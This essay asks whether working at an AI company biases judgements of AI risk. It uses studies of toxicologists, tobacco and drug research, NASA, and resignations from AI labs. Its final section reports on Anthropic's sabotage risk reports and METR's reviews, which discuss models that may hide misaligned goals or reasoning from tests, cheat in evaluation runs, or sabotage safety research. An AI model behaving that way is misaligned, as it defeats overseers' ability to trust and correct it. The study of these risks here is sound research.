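People can have a strong motive to believe something that is true. A company that profits from a safe product has a motive to call it safe, and the product may be safe. A safety organisation's fundraising likewise has no effect on whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Rejecting a claim only because of who gains from it is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of the reasons for it.

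People's motives affect how much others should learn from what they say. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and that the company that made it would call it safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 70% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' theorem, the company's assurance lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to about 7%. If the company instead says the model is unsafe, the chance rises to about 77%, because the company would rarely call a safe model unsafe.

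A company's admission that its model is dangerous is much weaker evidence if raising alarm benefits the company commercially. If the company would also call a safe model dangerous 10% of the time for the publicity, its warning raises the chance that the model is dangerous only to 25%. Readers therefore need to know whether the speaker's incentives favour or discourage a particular statement, and knowing that the speaker works for an AI company isn't enough to determine this.

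Motives matter less when people can check the evidence. If a developer publishes a test, its method and its failures, a critic can repeat the test without trusting the developer. An estimate of extinction risk on its own can't be checked this way, so readers rely much more on the judgement of the person giving it. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing is a reason to want more than Thomas's word that he is frightened, but it doesn't affect whether his fear is justified.

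## Employment and risk judgement in other industries

Studies of chemicals, tobacco and medicines have mostly found that people paid by an industry judge its products more favourably than other experts do. These studies draw on far more data than anyone has about AI. But few can show whether the job changed people's judgement, attracted people who were less worried to begin with, or taught them something that outsiders didn't know.

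### Toxicologists and tests that find cancer

Toxicologists estimate a chemical's danger to people largely by giving it to animals. In a survey published in 1992, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic asked members of the US Society of Toxicology how far they trusted this method. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter account of the work by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, reports that 170 toxicologists took part. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues describe similar surveys in Canada in 1993 (*Intuitive Toxicology II*) and in Britain in 1994 (*Evaluating Chemical Risks*, 1996). Roughly a third of each society's members replied.

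All three surveys included the statement that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans. The table shows the share of respondents who agreed.

| Survey | Toxicologists | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, published 1992 | 170 | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada, 1993 | 150 | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain, 1994 | 312 | 30% | 39% | 35% |

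Industry toxicologists agreed least often in every country, though the Canadian and British gaps could each be due to chance. The British percentages are consistent with groups of 118 people from industry and 84 academics. Two groups of that size with identical views would differ by 10 points or more about 16% of the time. The Canadian groups were smaller (about 38 and 60), and chance would produce a gap as large as theirs 11% of the time. For the two surveys combined, chance would produce gaps this large only about 4% of the time, and the American gap was bigger than either.

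Answers to another question make the pattern look more like bias. The surveys also asked toxicologists whether they agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, without mentioning what any test had found. In Britain, 52% of industry toxicologists agreed, compared with 37% of academics. When the statement specified that a test had found cancer, agreement fell by 22 percentage points in industry and rose by two among academics. In Canada, it fell by 26 points in industry and 13 among academics. Industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general about as much as academics did, or more, but their trust fell more when the result was bad for business.

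Animals in these tests receive very large doses, and 86% of all the British respondents agreed that the tests overestimate human risk because some effects occur only at high doses. Someone who believes this can trust a test that finds no cancer and doubt one that does without being inconsistent or self-interested. Industry toxicologists also did more product testing than academics, so they may have known this weakness better. The surveys can't separate the effect of that expertise from the effect of self-interest.

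Selection probably played a part too. British academics were much more likely than industry staff to see at least a moderate risk in prescription drugs and workplace chemicals, as the incentive explanation predicts. But they were also more likely to see that level of risk in alcohol and suntanning. Chemical companies have little to gain from their toxicologists' views on sunbathing, so some of the difference seems to reflect a general attitude to risk that people already had when they took the job.

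Gender can explain only a little of the difference between British academics and industry staff. Women saw more risk than men, and they made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry staff. To produce the 10-point gap on animal tests by itself, women's rate of agreement with the statement would have had to be about 63 percentage points higher than men's. Slovic and colleagues thought that separating the remaining causes would require research designed for that purpose.

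### Nuclear waste and radiation

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 American scientists and engineers on nuclear energy and waste. Those working for universities or for state and local governments saw greater risks than those working for federal organisations, for private research laboratories or as business consultants. Life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers, but the differences between employers remained after allowing for field of research. Training in different sciences therefore can't fully explain those differences, but they could arise entirely from who chooses, or is hired for, each kind of job.

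In a sample this large, a difference of about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale could be statistically significant, so a significant difference may be small. Federal scientists resembled the consultants, so the differences between employers don't simply follow the line between commercial and public.

Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues suggest why in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report on what appears to be the same survey. The scientists lived in Colorado and New Mexico, where the federal government runs large nuclear facilities. A federal scientist there could depend on the nuclear programme as much as any company employee. The report also covered 821 members of business associations in the two states, who saw slightly more risk in nuclear waste than the scientists did. The business members knew less about radiation than many of the scientists,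 but their answers suggest that working in business doesn't give someone a stake in every technology.

Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, separated what scientists believed about radiation from how cautious they wanted the rules to be. They surveyed 872 scientists at four US national laboratories and 865 members of a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety. About 70% of the laboratory scientists and 48% of the network members thought that radiation probably does little harm below some threshold dose.

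Respondents then chose which model of radiation's effects should underlie safety standards. Although the two groups disagreed about the science, they were about equally willing to err on the side of caution. Excluding people who gave no opinion, 53% of the laboratory scientists and 50% of the Union's members chose a more cautious model than the one they thought most likely to be correct, and fewer than 1% of either group chose a less cautious one.

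People join the Union of Concerned Scientists partly because of what they already believe, so this comparison can't show that anyone's employer changed their mind. Barke and colleagues name selection as a likely cause, along with the influence of peers and the interests of organisations. Neither side was clearly right. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence increasingly supported a model with no threshold, in which harm rises in proportion to dose. Most of the laboratory scientists and nearly half of the Union's members had thought otherwise.

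### Paid research on tobacco and drugs

A researcher's employer and funder predict their published conclusions even more strongly than their survey answers. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 reviews (13%) reached that conclusion.

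Authors with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to find no harm. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that they were "88 times more likely" to do so, but 88 is an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of probabilities. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for the industry authors and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94. The ratio fell to 88 after Barnes and Bero adjusted for article quality and other differences.

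That adjustment makes it difficult to attribute the difference to the quality of the scholarship, but selection could still explain it. A tobacco company could look for a scientist who already doubted the danger and pay for a review. The scientist might have reached the same conclusion without the money, but the company would still have changed what doctors and politicians read. Readers often couldn't tell who had funded a review, because three quarters of the articles didn't disclose it.

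For medicines, the effect is smaller, but there is much more evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., Cochrane, 2017) combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or device were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that it worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies were favourable overall, about 67% of sponsored ones would be. Only four papers compared findings on harm, too few to show whether sponsorship affected those findings.

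The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of the usual checks for bias, and more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The usual checks also don't cover a company's choice of what to test. A company that pays only for trials it expects to favour its product will get more favourable results even if every researcher is impartial.

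*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. ScienceBlog gives the example of the antidepressant Effexor, which did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by its maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Chance would produce a split at least that favourable to Wyeth about 12% of the time, so these 17 trials are weak evidence on their own, but Oostrom found the same tendency across many pairs of drugs.

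Publication bias, the tendency for favourable trials to be published more often than unfavourable ones, explained more of the result than differences in dosage, length and patients, which explained little. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of two equally good drugs, and its own drug does better in ten. If it publishes those ten and only three of the others, its drug will do better in 77% of the published trials. This could happen even if every published trial were honest and nobody misjudged the evidence.

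The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 highly cited, industry-sponsored trials. The results also tended to favour the sponsor, in 92% of trials with at least one author from industry and 79% of those without. Doctors may cite trials of successful treatments more often, which would raise both figures. Companies may also assign their own staff to trials of the most promising drugs, which would widen the gap between the two figures.

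Some fields show no clear effect of industry funding. According to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, only five of 11 studies in surgery found a link between sponsorship and favourable results. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of additives to infant formula. Yet 80% of the industry-funded trials had positive conclusions, compared with 64% of the independently funded ones, a ratio of 1.26, which is not far from Cochrane's 1.34. Only 11 trials were independently funded, so the review could easily have missed an effect of the usual size.

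### Engineers and managers at NASA

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report called *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

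NASA's shuttles flew 135 times before they retired in 2011. Two were lost, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of one loss in about 68 flights. If the true risk per flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%, compared with about one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

This comparison is biased in the engineers' favour, because Feynman collected their estimates after Challenger had exploded. A fairer test uses only the 110 flights that came later. The engineers' estimate implies a 67% chance of losing at least one of those flights, while the managers' implies a 0.1% chance. The engineers' estimate still fits the record of those flights far better, even though NASA redesigned the booster rockets after the accident and presumably made later flights safer.

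Feynman also gathered estimates of failure for the shuttle's main engines alone.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| An engineer at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The three rows for engineers fit the distance claim: the manufacturer's engineer was the least worried and the outside adviser the most. But the largest gap between neighbouring groups in the organisation was between NASA's managers and engineers, who worked for the same agency and whose estimates differed by a factor of more than 300. The adviser's estimate, the most distant, may also have been too high. If the adviser meant a failure that would destroy the shuttle, the estimate implied at most about a one-in-four chance of 135 flights without such a failure,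 and no shuttle was lost that way.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep its government funding, in which case the incentive would have affected what they said. Or they may have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers, which would put them in MacKenzie's certainty trough. It is impossible to tell from the estimates alone which explanation is right.

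Robert Lund's reversal on the night before the Challenger launch comes closer to isolating the effect of a person's role. Lund was vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. He at first supported his engineers, who advised against launching in the cold. After NASA officials objected, a more senior manager told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat", and Lund then joined the other managers in recommending the launch. His employer, training and temperament had not changed, so neither selection nor expertise explains the reversal. However, he may have changed only his recommendation and remained just as worried in private.

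*Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998) surveyed 19 senior managers at a large British chemical company and found that they saw less risk in chemicals than members of the British Toxicology Society did. But the toxicologists worked for many different employers, so the comparison mixes the effects of role, employer and scientific training.

### Comparing these industries with AI

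The shuttle's record eventually showed whose estimates were better, but AI extinction risk has no such record. Even the shuttle's record was misleading at first. Challenger's last launch followed 24 shuttle flights without a loss, which would happen 79% of the time if each flight carried a 1% risk. Feynman compared NASA's reliance on this record to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence about the next. Without a record, a difference in estimates between people with different employers doesn't show who is right. The toxicologist surveys, for example, found that industry staff were less worried than academics, but did not show that academics were more accurate.

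The drug studies apply best to risks that people can measure in particular AI models. An AI company, like a drug company, often chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. If it ran ten evaluations and published only the seven reassuring ones, it could mislead the public even if all seven were accurate. Oostrom suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers publicly commit to a trial's design before running it, may reduce this problem. AI companies could also pre-register their safety tests.

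The toxicologist surveys are the closest match to the surveys of AI researchers. Industry toxicologists were less worried than academic ones, while AI researchers in companies and universities gave the same median probability of extinction. But the medians could be equal even if the two groups of AI researchers differed as much as the toxicologists in the British or Canadian survey. A better comparison would be to ask AI developers and outside researchers how much they trust an evaluation before they know its result, and again after it finds something dangerous. If AI developers resemble industry toxicologists, their trust should fall more than that of outside researchers.

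In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that scientists' values and worldviews influence their judgements of risk most when they are working at the limits of their expertise. Estimating the risk of extinction from AI is well beyond those limits for almost everyone, so an employer's interests should be able to influence estimates more than they do in toxicology. Surprisingly, the AI surveys haven't found a large gap between estimates from companies and universities. Commercial employment may have little effect on these estimates, or it may raise some and lower others.

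AI leaders have also behaved differently from the managers in these older cases. NASA's managers were much less worried than their engineers, but many AI executives have signed public warnings, and Marks thought that concern at Anthropic rose with seniority. Tobacco companies paid for reviews that denied their products' harm, whereas Altman and Musk warned about superintelligence before they had any AI products to sell. However, warnings about future systems don't threaten current sales, so an AI executive's early warnings are a poor guide to how that person would respond to evidence against a product already on sale, which is what tobacco and chemical companies faced.

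## How joining and leaving sort people by belief

Hiring alone can make safety researchers more worried on average than product staff, even if no job ever changes anyone's mind. Take 900 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and half at 20%. Suppose 300 of them take safety jobs and 600 join product teams. If safety jobs draw nine worried people for every unworried one, the average estimate among safety researchers is

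0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%.

That leaves 180 worried people and 420 unworried ones for the product teams, or three for every seven, so the average there is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%.

The safety researchers' average is about two and a half times as high as the developers', even though no one has changed their estimate since before they applied. The medians would be further apart (20% and 2%), because the minority in each group doesn't affect the median.

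### Who takes which job

Some safety researchers were worried long before the work paid well. Evan Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since well before language models made money (Benton 2026, *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). In a 2022 talk, he guessed that a model which thought it could kill us would do so (Newton 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). He expressed this fear before Claude existed, so Claude's commercial success can't have caused it.

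Applicants also sort themselves between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and promised to emphasize safety more than its competitors did, according to Global News. Newton thinks Anthropic's sense of doom attracts talented people and, less often, drives them away.

Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview reprinted in The Bhutanese, he said that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI had many more people who were there for the money or hadn't thought about the stakes. Nolan reported that both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public, so commercial pressure alone can't easily explain the difference. But Coxon also said that leaks had made people at OpenAI reluctant to speak candidly, so he may have underestimated how worried they were.

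Frontier companies attract people who expect AI to become very powerful, as some of the researchers in Field's interviews pointed out. These people may be hopeful, frightened or both, so the typical estimate of extinction risk among a company's staff could be close to that among university researchers, even if the staff expect much faster progress. This would fit the equal medians in the 2023 survey by Grace's team.

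If people who expect AI to automate research soon are more likely to join companies, sceptics will make up a larger share of those who stay in universities, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, half of 100 new AI PhD graduates might expect this and half might doubt it. If 45 of the believers but only 25 of the sceptics join companies, five believers and 25 sceptics will stay in universities, so five in six of the new academics will be sceptics.

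Safety conferences select people further. The attendees of the February 2026 summit, whose median estimate was 25%, had chosen the field and then chosen to attend a meeting about existential security. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to do either, and someone worried about biased hiring software may work in AI ethics instead. Even weak preferences add up over several steps. Suppose equal numbers of people start out worried and unworried, and the worried are twice as likely to enter the field, twice as likely to be invited and twice as likely to accept. They will then outnumber the unworried at the conference by eight to one. If the worried and unworried hold the same estimates as before, 20% and 2%, the average at the conference would be 18%.

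### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Many of the researchers who issued public warnings when they left frontier companies had worked on safety, but Coxon helped build the models. He spent about three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because it was known for its safety work, according to a Wall Street Journal interview that Common Dreams quoted. He thought that work was earnest but came to believe that no company could develop the technology responsibly, and he resigned on 8 September.

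Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees don't own any of their shares until they have worked there for six. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left with none. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, however.

He told TIME that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He said AI progress was speeding up and wasn't under control, and cited recent results in mathematics and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He regretted his earlier work and said it had taken time to absorb the danger emotionally. His concern grew while he was working on AI capabilities and stood to gain valuable shares, although the incentive explanation predicts that such a job would reduce concern. But people whose worries fade at work don't resign over them, so resignations can't show whether concern more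 often grows or fades in these jobs.

Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard them "express fear privately", according to Axios. Before resigning, he talked to many colleagues and found broad agreement that the industry's course carried significant risks. He thought they stayed because of a kind of fatalism, in which they had accepted that the race would happen and felt the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

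Coxon could have overestimated how many colleagues agreed with him, since someone about to resign over safety may confide mainly in sympathetic ones. Others supported his account in posts that Zeteo collected. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called his view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. But Zeteo was collecting warnings, and employees who thought Coxon was wrong may have preferred not to argue with him in public.

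Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck News, objected in Fortune (2026) that Coxon had disclosed no specific wrongdoing. Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he feared competition would force it to cut corners. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what some developers believe than of misconduct at either company.

### Departures from OpenAI and Google

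David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years in which he wrote the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and should be as rigorous as nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

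Robinson objected mainly to learning by trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted his argument that releasing models and then fixing their problems "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. A colleague might agree with him about the size of the risk and still think that gradual releases are the best way to learn about it. Resignations therefore sort people by their trust in their employer's methods as well as by how dangerous they think AI is.

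Robinson also described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after three and a half years there. If so, most of the staff must have arrived more recently. The average view at such a company could change a great deal through hiring, even if nobody changed their mind.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about risk, which implies he was already worried while he worked there. Without an estimate from his time at Google to compare with his later ones, we can't tell whether leaving changed what he believed or only what he felt able to say.

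Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, thought pressure on what employees could say was also driving people away. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what staff could publish. He suspected that other safety researchers had left because they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it, though he couldn't speak for all of them. If he was right, incentives and sorting work together, because a company that discourages warnings will tend to lose the people who want to give them.

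People who leave one AI company often join another. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left that August for Anthropic and later moved to Thinking Machines. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November and also joined Thinking Machines. Such moves change the average level of worry within each company but not across the industry.

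Other people leave AI altogether. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 to study poetry. Global News quoted him as writing about how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". A survey of AI researchers would no longer include him.

### Whether worried staff should leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to resign in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of making the next model easier to release. He also rejected the claim that each company must win because only it can be trusted with the technology.

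Bengio admitted that motivated reasoning had once led him to play down colleagues' warnings. He couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and he told himself that others would fix any distant problem in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared. He was a university professor in those years, so his account suggests that attachment to one's work can bias judgement even without a job at an AI company.

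He also has a reason to want people to leave, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told his readers that organisations like it need more people. This doesn't make his argument wrong.

Bengio accepted that there are real reasons to stay at an AI company, since staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, said many safety researchers fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

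The strength of the replacement argument depends on who the replacement would be. Let s be the amount by which a researcher would reduce the risk by staying, r the amount by which their replacement would reduce it, and o the amount by which the researcher could reduce it elsewhere. Leaving is better when

o > s − r.

A safety researcher whose replacement would do 80% as much good needs to do only a fifth as much good outside the company to make leaving worthwhile. If the company would leave the post empty, the researcher would have to do at least as much good outside as inside. Someone who builds more capable models and thinks that this increases the risk is, by their own estimate, doing harm by staying. If their replacement would work just as fast, leaving wouldn't change that harm, so leaving to do anything useful about the risk would be an improvement.

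Staff who think their company makes the world safer by staying ahead will see capability work as helpful, so the same calculation may lead them to stay. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes this belief at Anthropic, where he led a research infrastructure team until about August 2026. He thinks that the company selects for altruistic people and that its leaders sincerely care about the world. But if altruists believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, they can more easily justify compromising on safety to keep it ahead. The company's apparent reluctance to make any decision that might cause it to fall behind disturbed him.

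Benton chose to join METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Benton doubted that restraint would get enough political support while people outside the companies couldn't see what the most advanced systems were doing, and wanted to show that independent checks are possible.

### How departures change the averages

If many worried employees took Bengio's advice, the staff who remained at the companies they left would appear less worried on average. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 staff, 300 put the risk at 20% and 700 put it at 2%, so the average estimate is 7.4%. If 100 of the worried employees leave, the average among the remaining 900 falls to 6.0%. If those 100 all join a safety nonprofit where 90 employees put the risk at 20% and ten put it at 2%, the average there rises from 18.2% to 19.1%. The gap between the two organisations then widens from 10.8 to 13.1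 percentage points.

A move can also lower both groups' average risk estimates. In this example, a product engineer who puts the risk at 12% is more worried than the average product employee but less worried than the average safety researcher. If the engineer switches to safety work, both groups will look less concerned.

Worried employees may also find it harder to stay once colleagues who shared their concerns have left. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI, citing a change in its culture after many important staff left.

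These departures complicate comparisons between safety staff at companies and those at nonprofits. If company staff were less worried, the reason could be their employer's influence, or it could be that the most worried people had moved to nonprofits. Samuel Marks's impression that senior employees at Anthropic are more concerned than junior ones also has more than one possible explanation. Senior employees may know more about the risks, but many of them may also have joined when Anthropic was small and attracted mostly people who were already afraid of AI.

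### Following people from one job to the next

A single survey can't distinguish sorting from incentives, because it records people's beliefs only after they have taken their jobs. The table shows two invented histories that would produce the same survey results.

| Cause of the gap | Safety researchers, first day | Safety researchers, survey | Product staff, first day | Product staff, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
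| Sorting | 18.2% | 18.2% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Incentives on belief | 11% | 18.2% | 11% | 7.4% |

Asking people what they used to think wouldn't solve the problem, since they may remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. A researcher would need to ask the same people the same question before and after they changed jobs, and compare them with similar people who stayed:

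effect of the move = (change among movers) − (change among stayers).

Academics who join AI companies should be compared with those who stay at universities, because news affects both groups' estimates. Suppose those who join lower their average estimate from 11% to 10% over a year, while those who stay raise theirs from 11% to 14% after a series of alarming incidents. The first group's average fell by only one percentage point, but the move lowered it by four points compared with staying.

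Zarkesh's account shows why one person's before-and-after story isn't enough to tell whether working at an AI developer lowers concern about risk. In the three months after he left Anthropic, he had hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, people in AI safety and journalists, and was surprised by how much his perspective shifted. We would expect this if working at Anthropic had held his concern down. But he had doubts before he left, his new contacts may have influenced him, and the autumn of 2026 brought a lot of worrying news about AI. He also mainly describes a change in his view of Anthropic rather than in his estimate of extinction risk.

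A good study would question people several times before they moved, because a change of belief can lead people to change jobs. Coxon became worried and then resigned. If most people's concern rises before they leave a company and stays level afterwards, sorting is the better explanation. If it stays level until they leave and then rises, their new surroundings or their freedom from the old employer probably caused the change. People who move because a partner has found work in another city would be especially useful to study, since their views on AI didn't prompt the move.

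Such a study could be kept to a practical size. If a tenth of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace's team moved between universities and companies within a few years, in equal numbers each way, there would be about 140 movers in each direction. If individual estimates typically shifted by about ten percentage points between surveys for various reasons, and everyone replied again, the study would have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 2.5 points. The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of AI experts and could look for the same effect by recording when panel members change jobs.

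The most informative people to follow would be those who, like Benton, leave a company's safety team for similar work at a nonprofit. If their risk estimates rose more than those of the colleagues who stayed, working at the company had probably kept their estimates lower. People who move from product work to safety work within one company would instead show the effect of the type of work, since their employer stays the same.

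## Developers and outside evaluators judging the same AI system

Anthropic publishes reports on how dangerous its own models are, and METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviews some of them. This is the cleanest comparison available, because both sides answer the same question about the same model. Most of the people involved at both organisations are safety researchers, so the comparison can't show what product staff think, but it does compare people who do similar work for different employers. If working for a developer lowers people's estimates of risk, Anthropic's staff should rate its models as safer than METR does.

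### How Anthropic's pilot report reached its verdict

In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered only the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. By sabotage they meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its makers' intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They left out other dangers, such as a novice using the model to help produce a biological weapon. Evan Hubinger was one of two colleagues who reviewed their work inside the company.

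The team identified nine ways sabotage could happen, including doing safety research badly on purpose, corrupting the data used to train later models, and interfering with decisions inside a government. They gave three reasons to think Opus 4 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of these ways. It often failed at tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing something complex. And it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. The evidence came from tests of its abilities, audits of its behaviour and experience with the model in use.

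An argument like this is strong if a catastrophe would require all three reasons to be wrong at once. If each had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1%. But if the third was 50% likely to be wrong whenever the second was, perhaps because both relied on tests that the model could recognise, the chance would be 0.5%. These figures are invented, since Bowman and colleagues described the risk only in words, as "very low, but not fully negligible".

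Anthropic also has to decide whether each model crosses thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on what precautions its models require. It had already decided that Opus 4 did not cross the relevant threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2025). No decision under the policy depended on the pilot report, which made it easy for the two sides to agree.

### Where METR disputed the reasoning

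In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that sabotage risk was low for Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, and accepted Anthropic's conclusion about all nine sabotage routes. But METR only "mostly" agreed that the model couldn't hide its reasoning and lacked stable dangerous goals.

METR listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. It thought a model might have bad goals without writing about them, so not finding such goals in its written reasoning was weaker evidence of their absence than Anthropic supposed. It also thought Anthropic had underestimated how much evaluation awareness could distort its alignment tests. Finally, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. METR still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, mainly because Opus 4 had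 limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

During the review, Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

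### Ratings of later models

METR continued to accept Anthropic's ratings in 2026, but its criticisms became more serious. The table compares the verdicts of Anthropic, METR and Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator independent of both organisations.

| Model and risk | Anthropic's rating | Outside rating | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and 4.1, sabotage | Very low but not negligible | METR agrees | Whether tests would reveal hidden misalignment |
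| Opus 4.6, sabotage | Very low but not negligible | METR agrees | Strength of the alignment tests and limits on the model's abilities |
| Opus 4.6, automated research | Very low | METR agrees, using other evidence | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
| Mythos 5, automated research | Well below human engineers | METR: probably can't fully automate projects lasting weeks | METR's tests set no upper limit on its abilities |
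| Models of 15 July 2026, automated research | Low | METR: low, but a warning threshold may have been crossed | Whether AI progress had doubled in speed |
| Mythos 5.2, automated research | Threshold not crossed | METR: probably can't fully automate AI research. Mowshowitz: disagrees about the threshold | Whether AI progress had doubled in speed |
| Mythos 5.2, misalignment | Low | Mowshowitz tentatively agrees | None about the rating |

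METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rates as "uncertain" one of Anthropic's main claims about Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR had seen minor misbehaviour that those tests missed, and suspected there was more. In measuring the abilities of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, it had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't checked both models in the same way.

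METR was most critical of Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, which came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

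Following up only the worrying answers can easily let motivated reasoning affect a result, although METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. Also, the most reassuring answer available was that the chance was below 50%, so an employee who put it at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%.

METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating but disagreed substantially about whether Anthropic had justified it. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the rating if it had to rely on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

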